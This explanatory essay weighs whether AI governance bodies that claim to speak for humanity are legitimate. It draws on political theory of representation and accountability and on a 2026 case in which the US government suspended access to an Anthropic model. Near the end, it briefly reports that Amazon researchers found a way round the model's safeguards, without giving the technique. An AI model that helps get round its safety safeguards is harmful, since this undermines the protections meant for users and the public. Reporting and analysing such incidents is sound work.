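# Legitimacy of AI governance bodies that claim to represent all of humanity, compared with democratic and legal accountability

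## Representation, accountability and legitimacy explained

Several bodies claim to speak for all of humanity on artificial intelligence (AI). They include United Nations forums, assemblies of ordinary people from many countries, mass consultations through chatbots, and the boards and trusts of AI companies that name humanity as their beneficiary. No world electorate voted for any of them. Whether they should still have a say, and how much, depends on their legitimacy, meaning their right to make decisions that others have good reason to accept or obey. Legitimacy is a moral standing distinct from popularity, so an unpopular court can have it. Political theorists developed most of the tools for judging legitimacy with parliaments and ministries in mind, and these tools fit a world body less well.

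The Global Assembly is an example from outside AI. In 2021 a group of civil society organisations brought together 100 people from around the world, over video calls, to discuss climate change. Promotional videos called the assembly "a snapshot of the human family". Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, thought the phrase fair as a description of the members' backgrounds. But those backgrounds don't show who gave the members the job or who could have removed them. The organisers were open about who had given them the job. According to the Global Assembly's *About us* page, specialists in citizen engagement founded it independently of governments, with money from the Scottish Government and four other funders. The organisers were vaguer about who could remove the members, and the evaluators recommended that any future assembly clarify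 its lines of accountability.

The Global Assembly was a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers usually adjust the lottery, which political scientists call sortition, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and country.

In this case, an algorithm drew 100 points on the map, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. A local organisation near each point then found four to six willing people, and a second draw selected one person from each pool while keeping the whole group balanced. People selected this way have neither campaigned for a place nor been elected.

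### Five senses of representation

Accounts of the role of the Global Assembly's hundred members differ. In the assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, the members wrote that a lottery had selected them "to represent the interests of the citizens". According to the glossary that Curato and colleagues adapted from the organisers' report, members "represented only themselves", though together they approximated a sample of the world's population. The apparent contradiction may only reflect different senses of "represent".

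The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated those senses in a 1967 book that most later writers on the subject start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists them with the test for each. Authorisation is the process by which a representative comes to hold power, such as an election or an appointment. Accountability is the ability of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or at least to get a response. These two tests can establish only that a representative holds her seat properly and that somebody can remove her from it, not whether she does the job well. Resemblance, which Pitkin called descriptive representation, means likeness in appearance, experience or interests, and the test is how accurate the likeness is. Symbolic representation means standing for people as a flag or a monarch does, and the test is how far they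 accept the symbol. Substantive representation is work done for others, and the test is whether the outcomes serve them. Pitkin cared most about this sense, and defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

Suppose a town has to redraw its bus routes. A local charity draws twelve residents by lot, matched to the town by age, sex and neighbourhood, and asks them for a plan. Meanwhile, the elected council hires an engineer from another city. The twelve residents resemble the town's population, but they face no consequences if their plan cuts off the hospital. The council can question the engineer about the hospital and dismiss her, although she wasn't chosen to resemble the residents. Either plan might be good. A retired driver who has no authority but keeps writing to the newspaper about the night shift may do more for night workers than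 the charity and the council together.

Pitkin thought that descriptive representation left "no room for representation as accountability", because a person can answer for what she did but hardly for her age or birthplace. Later theorists found this too severe. Jane Mansbridge argues that descriptive representation is worth having in particular circumstances, for instance when a group has learned to distrust outsiders, or when its interests are still too unformed for an outsider to state. Anne Phillips adds that people long excluded from politics raise issues that everyone else overlooked. These are good reasons to care who sits on a governance body, but they don't give the people outside it any way to hold its members to account. Iris Marion Young raised a different problem, that no one person can represent many people without leaving some of them out. Her example was a Latino representative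 who ends up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. When a hundred people represent about eight billion, far more must be left out.

### Who may refuse the claim

Pitkin's list treats representation as something a body has or lacks. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, proposed starting instead with the claim to represent. In his scheme, a *maker* presents a *subject* to an *audience* as standing for an *object*, which is related to a *referent*. In the Global Assembly's case, the organisers (maker) presented a hundred members (subject) to the world's leaders (audience) as standing for the human family (object). The referent is the actual population of the earth. Saward separates object from referent because the object is always a portrayal, and the maker chooses what it shows. "The human family" is a flattering portrayal because it suggests common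 interests and leaves out that oil exporters and islands threatened by rising seas want different things from a climate conference.

The scheme also shows that the claim is not addressed mainly to the people it is about. The members' declaration names "world leaders and decision-makers" as its main audience. Saward's best-known example is similar. In 2004 the singer Bono said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, and Saward's *What's going on in representation?* quotes him as adding, "They haven't asked me to represent them." Saward holds that any such claim, including an elected politician's, is open to what he calls reading back, where someone it portrays asks what right the claimant has to tell them what they want. But people can only reject a claim they have heard, and most of humanity has never heard of the bodies that speak in its name, so their silence cannot count as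 consent.

Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating them as one, for example by inviting them to stand in for a group or by taking their word for what its members want. This can happen to people who do not want the role or do not know they have it. Salkin is firm that being treated as a representative is not authorisation. A body that world leaders invite to speak for humanity gains influence over those leaders, but humanity has still not authorised it.

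Saward meant his scheme as a tool for analysis and initially set aside the question of which claims are good. Without an answer, the scheme can't rule out a skilful claimant with a credulous audience. His later answer, in an abstract from *Making Representations*, is that a claim gains a measure of democratic legitimation when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which constituency is appropriate, and a group of ministers is a poor candidate when the claim is to represent humanity.

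### Accountability in three stages

Organisations like to call themselves accountable, and Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes two things they may mean by it. Accountability can be a virtue, which an organisation has if it is open, fair and conscientious, or a mechanism through which someone else can call the organisation to account. An organisation can have the virtue without being subject to any such mechanism.

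For the mechanism, Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives a definition that one can check against facts. There is an actor and there is a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single superior. The relationship between them runs through three stages:

1. **Information.** The actor is obliged to tell the forum what it did and to justify it.
2. **Debate.** The forum can put questions and challenge the answers.
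3. **Consequences.** The forum passes judgement, and the actor may suffer (or benefit) as a result.

American regulation of medical devices that contain AI goes through all three stages. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates it the strongest case of accountability among six AI governance arrangements. Manufacturers submit evidence before a device is sold, and a public database collects reports of harm afterwards. Advisory committees and Congress ask questions. The Food and Drug Administration can order recalls or take a device off the market. Rost contrasts this with software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending for American courts, where trade secrecy obstructs the first stage. The ratings are one analyst's judgement.

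Several details of Bovens's definition of accountability matter for world bodies. The forum need not have appointed the actor, just as courts judge officials they did not hire. The consequences need not be legal, and public disgrace can be enough. The forum does not have to punish anybody, but it must be able to, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. By this standard, publishing documents is not accountability, although it helps a forum that already exists. Consultation does not qualify either, however many people take part, because it gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability requires the actor to answer for its conduct afterwards. Bovens made this criticism of the European Commission, which had offered wider participation as a way of becoming more accountable, and it could also be made of AI companies that survey the public.

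Mansbridge disagrees about how much sanctions matter. She points out that they often fail, and that choosing a representative who already shares your aims, then expecting explanations from her, can take less effort than monitoring and punishing one who doesn't. Sanctions still have a minor role in her model. The argument is strong for a legislator whom voters chose for her convictions. It applies poorly to a world body, because the world's population did not choose its members, and careful selection protects the aims of whoever does the selecting.

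### Answering to the affected or to the appointers

A body can pass through all three stages and still answer to the wrong people. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish a delegation model, in which those in power answer to whoever entrusted them with it, from a participation model, in which they answer to the people their decisions affect.

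Grant and Keohane's main example is the World Bank. Governments created it and fund it, and the large financial powers control its executive board through weighted votes. Senior officials who badly antagonise the United States government have to resign. Under the delegation model, this is how accountability should work. But the Bank's policies affect poor people in borrowing countries, who have no comparable power over it, so it does badly under the participation model. Grant and Keohane use this difference to explain why the two sides in arguments about globalisation talk past each other. Bank officials think campaigning organisations answer to nobody, while the campaigners think the Bank does not answer to the people it affects.

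In a national democracy, the conflict between accountability to those who grant power and accountability to those affected by it mostly disappears, because voters belong to both groups. The conflict remains at world level, and Grant and Keohane doubt that letting all affected people participate can resolve it, since anyone who buys petrol would then be entitled to a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They also find no global public that could fill the role of voters. No legal institution defines such a public, and few people think of themselves as belonging to it. In surveys across 70 countries in the 1990s, 15% of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world. The surveys are old, but the legal point does not depend on them.

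Grant and Keohane also observe that nobody remotely representative of the world's population authorised the creation of companies and campaigning organisations. The same is true of the Global Assembly, whose organisers presented this as a strength. In their *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, they promised that governments, funders and institutions would have "absolutely no influence over the process". That is a sensible guard against capture, but it also removes the controls that a delegation model relies on, apart from a funder's freedom to refuse the next grant. The people affected received no controls in exchange. On paper, the World Bank is more tightly supervised than the Global Assembly.

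### Legitimacy and the belief in it

The Global Assembly's organisers want a permanent successor that over half of the world's population recognises by 2030. A survey that found such recognition would be measuring perceived legitimacy, the extent to which people believe that a body has the right to decide. People can mistakenly believe that a body has this right, or fail to recognise it in a body that does.

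Enthusiasts for citizens' assemblies easily confuse public approval with authorisation. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, wrote that 70% of French people knew of their country's citizens' convention on climate and that 62% of those supported the vast majority of its proposals. It called this "a powerful mandate for change". On those figures, only about 43% of French people both knew of the convention and supported most of what it proposed. More importantly, people can like a body's proposals without thinking it is entitled to impose them. A mandate requires an act of authorisation, and answering a poll is not one.

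Whether people believe a body is legitimate still affects what it can do in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, a non-profit devoted to developing AI for the benefit of humanity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Landemore and Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that the decision collapsed partly because the board lacked legitimacy, and they note that its explanations were vague. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but other people were unwilling to go along with the decision, so the episode is better evidence about perceived legitimacy than about the board's right to decide.

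Theorists give three main answers to where the right to make binding decisions comes from. One is participation: a decision binds people because they had an equal say in it. AI companies have adopted the language of participation, but in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) are sceptical of the results, because the company usually picks the questions and keeps the power to decide which recommendations are feasible. They want outsiders to be able to challenge decisions as well as contribute to them, supported by independent information and some separation of powers.

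Another source of legitimacy is fair procedure. A court has legitimacy because it follows known rules and gives reasons, even though hardly anyone takes part in its judgments. International organisations gain legitimacy in the same way when they follow their charters. Rost bases a test on the reasons alone, asking whether the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept its justification.

The remaining answer is good results, which can conflict with procedure. Grant and Keohane cite the independent commission that examined NATO's 1999 war against Serbia. It judged the war technically illegal under the United Nations Charter but legitimate, because its purpose was to protect an innocent population. Anyone uneasy with that verdict probably gives procedure more weight than the commission did. Another drawback of basing authority on results is that nobody can inspect them until the body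 has used its power.

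## Stating the claim and choosing the standard it must meet

Most claims to represent humanity are too vague to test, because no fact about the body could show them to be false. Writing down four things turns such a claim into one that can fail:

- *Population.* Whom does the body stand for? "Humanity" may mean everyone alive, everyone whom a decision affects, or everyone who will ever live.
- *Subject matter.* Which decisions does the claim cover? A group that fairly reflects opinion on chatbots for children may be no guide to opinion on military AI.
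- *Power.* Does the body want to advise, to set a standard, to bind others, or to veto what they do?
- *Comparator.* Which existing institution does the body claim to improve on, and in what respect?

Calling a body "more representative" means nothing without saying what it is being compared with, and this is the easiest part of the claim to leave out. Suppose the organisers of a world citizens' assembly on AI say that it would be more representative than the United Nations. If they mean the General Assembly, where each of 193 countries has one vote, the citizens' assembly would match the world's population more closely by nationality. In an assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to population, India would have about 18 members and Tuvalu, with some 10,000 inhabitants, almost certainly none. But people would have less control over who represents them. Indian voters can replace their government,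 which can replace its ambassador at any time, whereas no Indian outside the citizens' assembly could replace any of the 18 members.

Organisers can also make their body look better by choosing a weak comparator. Almost any worldwide lottery produces a group that resembles the world's population more closely than an AI company's board does. The fairest comparator is the institution that would make the decision if the new body did not exist. For the release of a new AI model, that means the company and its national regulators, because the UN General Assembly has little role in such decisions.

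To make a complete claim, organisers might say that their assembly of 100 people advises governments, on behalf of everyone alive, on whether AI systems may try to change their users' political opinions. They would also say that its members match the world's population in age, sex and nationality more closely than the world's legislators do. A critic can then count the members and find, for example, that too few are over 60. The critic can also see that the organisers have claimed no right to bind anybody and have said nothing about being accountable to anybody.

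### The ladder of powers

There are several steps between advising and binding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) arranges them by how much of a decision an organisation hands over to a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly. The paper takes the idea from the standard levels of automation in cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. Its running example is an organisation that needs rules on how far its AI may go in persuading people.

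| Level | What the democratic process does | How the persuasion rules come about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The organisation writes them alone |
| 1. Inform | Gives advice when the organisation asks for it | The organisation turns the advice into rules as it sees fit |
| 2. Specify | Produces a finished decision | The rules take effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes them in a way it fixed beforehand |
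| 3. Bind | Produces a decision that nobody can veto | The rules take effect if they are feasible |
| 4. Initiate | Starts automatically when an agreed condition arises | A binding process begins, for instance, whenever the organisation is about to deploy a new model |
| 5. Metagovernance | Decides when and how such processes happen | The organisation no longer controls the procedure at all |

A body can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, made up of outsiders, reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Ovadya and colleagues place the board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, which bind the company, and at level 1 for its advice on general policy. They add that Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative. Meta did intend its Community Forums on AI to be representative, but they have less power than the board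 because they only inform the company's decisions.

Up to level 3 in the table, the organisation still decides whether to ask a question and which one to ask, though organisers rarely mention this. So a company could promise to obey every assembly it convenes and then never convene one on an important issue.

The ladder has no level for a body that can block decisions but not make them. At level 2 the organisation holds the veto, but some proposals would give one to the public's representatives. A veto can only keep things as they are, so whether it is weaker than a power to bind depends on who prefers them that way. For example, a veto restrains companies if it applies to the release of a model, but protects them if it applies to new safety rules.

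### Who makes up the population

Theorists of democracy use two main principles to decide who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes only the people it binds.

The difference is large when one country makes a decision about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Suppose a national regulator must decide whether to let a company release such a model, which the company plans to sell worldwide. A translator in Manila may lose work to the model, and a hospital in Oslo may face attacks that criminals planned with it. The all-affected principle gives the translator and the hospital's patients as good a claim to a say as citizens of the regulator's country have. The all-subjected principle gives them no claim, because the regulator's order binds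 the company but not them.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle reaches further than it seems to. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. If the regulator blocks the release, the translator keeps her work and the model doesn't affect her. But what the regulator decides depends on who takes part in deciding, so nobody can settle who should decide by first listing the people affected. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. He knew this was impractical, and one fallback he considered was to compensate outsiders for harm from decisions on which they had no vote.

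Many people take Goodin's conclusion as a reason to drop the principle. Robert Nozick had already offered a counterexample in 1974. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Grant and Keohane make the same point about institutions with their remark about petrol buyers and OPEC. David Miller objects instead that democracy needs people who trust one another enough to accept losing a vote, and that no such trust unites everyone a decision affects. A milder response is to give people influence in proportion to their stake in the decision. That deals with the petrol example, but whoever measures the stakes then has a good deal of power over the result.

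Ovadya and colleagues suggest a narrower test, under which the case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify using one. Nozick's example fails this test if we think the suitors can look elsewhere, but the release of a frontier model probably passes. The test helps identify when a company should stop deciding alone, but it doesn't settle who else should take part or establish that everyone should have an equal vote.

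The all-subjected principle has the advantage of matching how states already work, since law binds residents and residents can generally vote. But this principle, too, can include people outside the state. Arash Abizadeh has argued that a state's border laws coerce the foreigners they keep out, who should therefore have a say in them. Goodin later pointed out that many national laws apply to people abroad. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the Union.

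Software may further widen the group of people who count as subjects. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI systems already govern, because they rank speech, filter job applicants and sort claims for benefits. On that view, a woman lives under a foreign model's rules if it rejects her application, even though no law orders her to do anything. But "subjected" then starts to mean "seriously affected", and the two principles merge. If the word keeps its legal sense, the all-subjected principle gives the regulator's citizens nearly all the say over the release and leaves out the patients in Oslo, who may have the most to lose. It seems better to keep the legal sense and accept that outsiders have a different kind of claim. They can fairly ask for a hearing, and for compensation if they are harmed, without having an equal vote on every foreign licence.

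Future people are the hardest case. Frontier AI may affect them more than anyone alive, so the all-affected principle seems to include them. But if they had equal votes, they could always outvote the living, because they may be far more numerous. Some decisions also determine who will be born, and it is hard to say that such a decision wronged a person who would otherwise never have existed. The all-subjected principle gives future people a claim only to the extent that today's rules will still bind them, and later generations can repeal most rules, though they cannot undo a catastrophe.

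Under either principle, future people cannot authorise a representative, dispute what she says about them or remove her. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, but Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who therefore answers to people alive today. An organisation that includes future people in its population can claim to speak for many more people, none of whom can contradict it. So it is safer to leave them out of the count of people represented and treat their interests as a limit on what any body may decide, as a constitution limits a parliament.

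### Can a world institution be democratic?

National democracy is the obvious standard for the claim, but Dahl (1999), in *Can international organizations be democratic?*, thought that no international organisation could meet it. He argued that even in democratic countries, citizens find it very hard to control their own government's foreign policy. An international system is larger and more distant, so he saw little reason to expect that citizens of many countries could control it as well as they control their governments at home.

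The argument is strong, and it applies to AI with little change because negotiations over AI are also foreign affairs. But it concerns only whether such organisations are democracies. Denying them a right to decide would require a further argument that only democracies can have that right, and courts and central banks are not democracies either.

Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, objects that critics of international bodies tend to compare them with an ideal democracy of equal, informed and active citizens. No country has ever had one, so every institution fails the comparison. He would compare international bodies with democracies as they actually run, where most people ignore most issues and legislatures deliberately hand some decisions to politically insulated officials. Voters do not approve new medicines, for instance, because few have the expertise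 or time. Democracies also stop majorities from overriding basic rights, because a majority cannot credibly promise that later majorities will respect them. Moravcsik says an international organisation deserves the benefit of the doubt if it does about as well as the national systems it partly replaces.

He tests this by judging the European Union against four ideas of what democracy is for: protecting liberty, making decision-makers answer to voters, offsetting the power of wealth, and fostering informed deliberation. He finds the Union within the normal range for advanced industrial democracies on each of them. He warns against assuming that other organisations would do as well.

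That warning matters for AI because Moravcsik's defence of the Union relies on particular controls, including elected national governments, a European Parliament with growing powers, and institutions that check one another. A body made up of volunteers or lottery winners may have none of these. His method still applies to such a body, but the body may well fail the comparison that the Union passed, so its defenders can't rely on the Union's result alone.

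### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, accept that global democracy is not feasible for now and look for a standard that does not depend on it. They say people have reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules whatever they think of any particular rule, much as club members follow club rules because they agreed to. Legitimacy requires less than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because supporting only fully just institutions would block those that might make the world more just.

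They first reject the view that an institution is legitimate because states lawfully agreed to create it. Many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. Such states lack legitimacy, so they cannot confer it by signing a treaty. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto. Consent from democratic states counts for more, but it is not enough. A small democracy would find it very hard to stay out of the World Trade Organization, so its consent is barely voluntary. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens, who tend to be richer than the people outside.

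Their own standard has five main parts:

- *Continuing consent of democratic states.* The institution keeps the agreement of democracies that respect rights. A few may refuse without destroying its legitimacy.
- *Minimal moral acceptability.* It does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- *Comparative benefit.* It provides something that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
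- *Integrity.* What it does matches its stated procedures and goals.
- *Transparency.* Outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can use that information to challenge whom it answers to and for what.

Buchanan and Keohane's example of lost integrity is the United Nations Oil-for-Food programme. It let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food, and Iraq sold $64.2 billion worth. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. In Buchanan and Keohane's view, the charge that the UN's own overseers had not followed its accountability procedures was worse.

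Transparency also gives outsiders an indirect way to judge an institution under the scheme. They can rarely measure its benefits, but they can tell when it refuses to release the figures. Buchanan and Keohane compare it with a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which leads a sensible buyer to infer the worst. Somebody independent, such as a campaigning organisation or a newspaper, has to collect the information and make it understandable. The inference is less reliable for AI than for trade or fisheries, since a body may have good reasons to withhold test results that would help someone build a weapon. It would then need an inspector who can see the results in confidence.

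The standard has other problems when applied to AI. Most companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese. Under the consent condition, American refusal to take part counts against a world body but Chinese refusal does not, even though the body would have trouble delivering any benefit if China ignored it. A new body also has no record, so its comparative benefit has to be guessed from its design. And an assembly that only gives advice does not claim a right to rule, so much of the standard does not apply to it.

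A critic might reasonably worry most about how the standard weighs its conditions. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the moral, benefit and integrity conditions it meets, and the more fully it meets them, but the conditions are not strict requirements. They say that important protection for human rights could excuse a lack of integrity if the alternatives were worse, but that success in freeing trade could not excuse human rights abuses. The reader has to judge the cases between these two examples. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone will value preventing this so highly that almost any body would pass. The standard cannot settle disagreement about whether AI poses that risk.

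### Who can authorise a decision about AI?

Erman and Furendal apply a stricter test in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. A body that decides on behalf of others must have their authorisation. This authorisation can be direct, as when European citizens elect the European Parliament, or delegated, as when governments with a mandate appoint members of the European Commission. They call an actor with such authorisation a *democratic agent*.

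AI companies do not qualify, because governments listen to them for their expertise and economic weight, and neither amounts to permission from the public. Erman and Furendal hold that even a company that faithfully conveyed citizens' concerns in a negotiation would lack authority from the rightful source. At most, companies can be *agents of democracy*, which strengthen values such as openness and accountability but have no right to decide for anyone. Even this assumes that they are sincere and not just trying to attract customers. States can, however, give non-state bodies a mandate. They did so in the Geneva Conventions, which charged the International Committee of the Red Cross with monitoring humanitarian law, and could in principle do the same for an AI watchdog.

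The distinction also applies outside companies. A privately organised assembly may be an excellent agent of democracy, but it can decide for others only after somebody with authority delegates the decision to it.

However, Buchanan and Keohane observe that in a long enough chain of delegation, voters' influence becomes merely nominal by the end. If a parliament elects a government, which appoints a minister, who votes for a commission, which picks an expert panel, each step is properly authorised, but voters still don't know that the panel exists. So any finding that a body was authorised should include the number of steps back to an election. For many of the world's people, the chain doesn't lead back to a free election.

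Abiri starts instead with whether the public recognises a power as rightful. He argues that good performance does not produce this recognition. Social media gave people far more reach than earlier media did, but the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. He proposes three principles for regulation. *Integration* means placing AI rules in institutions that a community already treats as authoritative. *Familiarity* means giving reasons in forms that local people find credible. *Contestation* means real reconsideration, with impartial review and redress.

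Abiri's test therefore measures perceived legitimacy, and a government with good propaganda could pass much of it. The exception is contestation, which requires that a procedure actually exist. A world body would have the most difficulty with the principle of integration, because no institution has that standing with people everywhere, and a form of reasoning that persuades people in one country may seem foreign in another. A body that worked through national parliaments and courts would meet this principle more easily than one that addressed humanity directly.

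### Whether more power calls for a stricter standard

It seems natural to require more of a body as it moves from giving advice toward making binding decisions. The best reason is that people can judge advice on its merits and ignore it if it is bad, whereas a binding decision is supposed to hold even for those who think it mistaken. Those people need some reason to accept the decision other than its content, and that reason has to come from how the body was set up and how it conducts itself.

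Ovadya and colleagues argue that an organisation that binds itself to a poorly informed or unrepresentative process may lock in a bad decision. They would therefore check the quality of the process before raising its level, including whether it can withstand manipulation and whether outsiders can follow it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a classification by Han that sorts arrangements by binding power and democratic process, and places the most pressing problems where there is binding power without democratic process.

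One objection to the rule is that formal power is a poor measure of real power. If ministers adopt everything an advisory panel recommends, the panel in effect governs, and a light standard lets it do so without scrutiny. Organisers who want influence without accountability would then have good reason to call their body advisory.

A more serious objection is that the rule protects whoever holds power now. Unelected companies already decide when to release frontier models. If a proposed regulator must satisfy every condition before it may bind them, the high standard leaves those decisions with companies that satisfy none of the conditions. Buchanan and Keohane's account allows for this objection, because they would expect less of an institution when its benefits are large and the alternatives are grim.

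Neither objection defeats the rule, but both change how to apply it. The panel that ministers always obey belongs at the level that matches its actual influence, whatever its charter calls it. Any company or other institution used for comparison must face the same questions as the new body, or the new body will be held to a stricter standard. When the alternatives are grim, Buchanan and Keohane also require reason to believe that the institution has the means and the will to correct its defects, a condition that people arguing from urgency tend to forget. Emergency powers with an expiry date and an outside reviewer could meet it, but permanent powers without a reviewer could not. Ovadya and colleagues note that even a binding process can have a time limit, such as two years, so a body can earn a higher level gradually.

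### Six questions for any body

These standards overlap enough to support a short set of questions about any body that claims to represent humanity, each of which can be answered with a fact that someone can look up. The last column of the table lists the nearest part of Rost's April 2026 rubric for AI governance arrangements.

| Question | What would answer it | Nearest dimension in Rost's rubric |
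|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The vote, law, treaty or charter that gave it this power | Legitimacy |
| Who is in the room? | The members' traits set beside those of the stated population | None |
| Whose views reach the text? | The drafts, the votes and the names of those who wrote the final version | None |
| Who can demand reasons? | A named forum whose questions the body has to answer | Accountability, legitimacy |
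| Who can sanction or remove? | A written power to do so, and cases of its use | Accountability |
| What can an injured person do? | A complaint procedure or court that can grant a remedy | Non-domination |

Taking part in a body does not guarantee influence over what it writes, because even a perfectly balanced group can sign a document that its facilitators wrote. Similarly, a parliament may be able to summon a body's chair every month without being able to dismiss her. Even the power to dismiss her does not help a person whom the body has already harmed, unless that person can also get a hearing, a reversal, compensation or an order for the body to stop.

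Rost's rubric has six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, non-domination, subsidiarity and institutional resilience. Corrigibility here means that someone outside can correct or halt the AI system. Non-domination means that affected people can effectively contest decisions, so nobody holds unchecked power over them. Subsidiarity means that decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them. Rost assessed six arrangements using one question per dimension and graded each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing, which produced 36 ratings. The grades have written indicators. For example, an arrangement is strained on non-domination if channels for challenging decisions exist but face serious barriers, and failing if no effective channel exists.

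The two sets of questions test different things. Rost's questions test whether an arrangement can govern AI systems, so they cover whether it has the power to shut a system down and can keep working under stress. They don't cover whether members resemble the public, which is the main thing citizens' assemblies offer. A comparison that used Rost's rubric alone would therefore leave out both the best evidence for bodies that claim to represent humanity and their most common exaggeration.

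The rubric's legitimacy grade also combines democratic authorisation with the quality of the public reasons, which are worth assessing separately. Rost considers the EU AI Act the most democratically authorised arrangement in the sample but still grades its legitimacy as strained, partly because unelected standards bodies turn its principles into technical rules. A reader who sees only "strained" cannot tell that an elected parliament passed the law. With separate questions, the Act does well on authorisation and worse on whose views reach the text.

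In the companion paper, Rost treats each dimension as a necessary condition, so failing any one makes a proposal inadequate, but concedes that existing unelected institutions do not fully satisfy all six. The ratings support this, since all six arrangements are strained or failing on at least one dimension, even American medical device regulation, which does best. Buchanan and Keohane's more flexible approach avoids condemning every arrangement, but it lets a strong result on one condition hide a gap in another.

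The ladder of powers offers a middle course between the two, in which the requirements grow with a body's powers. An advisory body mainly needs good answers about who takes part, whose views reach the text and who can demand reasons. A body that can bind people or veto decisions also needs authorisation, someone who can remove its members, and a remedy for those it harms. More diverse members cannot make up for the lack of any of these last three, so it makes no sense to add the six answers into a single score.

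The six questions also depend less on one analyst's judgement than Rost's grades do. Rost calls for independent raters and lists three ratings that another analyst could reasonably reverse. Analysts can more easily agree on whether a charter contains a power of dismissal than on whether accountability is "adequate". They must still judge whether anyone would dare to use that power, and past dismissals are the best evidence.

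## The comparison case: how national law and elections hold AI decisions to account

Any world body that wants a say over frontier models has to improve on national law and elections as they work in practice. The US government severely tested both between March and June 2026, when it took three legal actions against the AI company Anthropic.

Democracies have seven main ways of holding such decisions to account.

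| Mechanism | Who can start it | What it can force | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | The calendar, or in some countries a lost confidence vote | Removal of the government | Two to five years |
| Legislative inquiry | A committee; single members can only ask | Testimony, documents, a smaller budget | Weeks to months |
| Rule-making | The agency | Published reasons and an answer to public comments | Months to years |
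| Judicial review | Someone whom the decision harms | Suspension or cancellation of the decision | Weeks for a pause, months for a judgment |
| Liability suit | Someone who has suffered an injury | Compensation and disclosure of evidence | A year or more |
| Freedom of information | Anyone | Release of records, or a list of those withheld | Weeks by law, often months or years |
| Press | Anyone with a source | Nothing directly | Days |

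Every mechanism in the table except rule-making can begin without the permission of whoever made the decision. This standard is demanding for a new body, since it corresponds to level 4 or above on Ovadya and colleagues' ladder.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to draw up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

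Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred any foreign national from using either version. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered the company's own foreign staff. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

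The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version, in which David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the flaw could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company later tested the one working attack in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models could also produce it.

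Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that nobody independently validated the government's claim of danger and that there was no public written record. This objection holds even if the government was right about the danger. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and without published findings, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on sound security reasons or was vindictive.

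Negotiation between Anthropic and the government ended the ban. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic had something to offer in the talks, but the customers who had lost a product they were paying for had no part in them.

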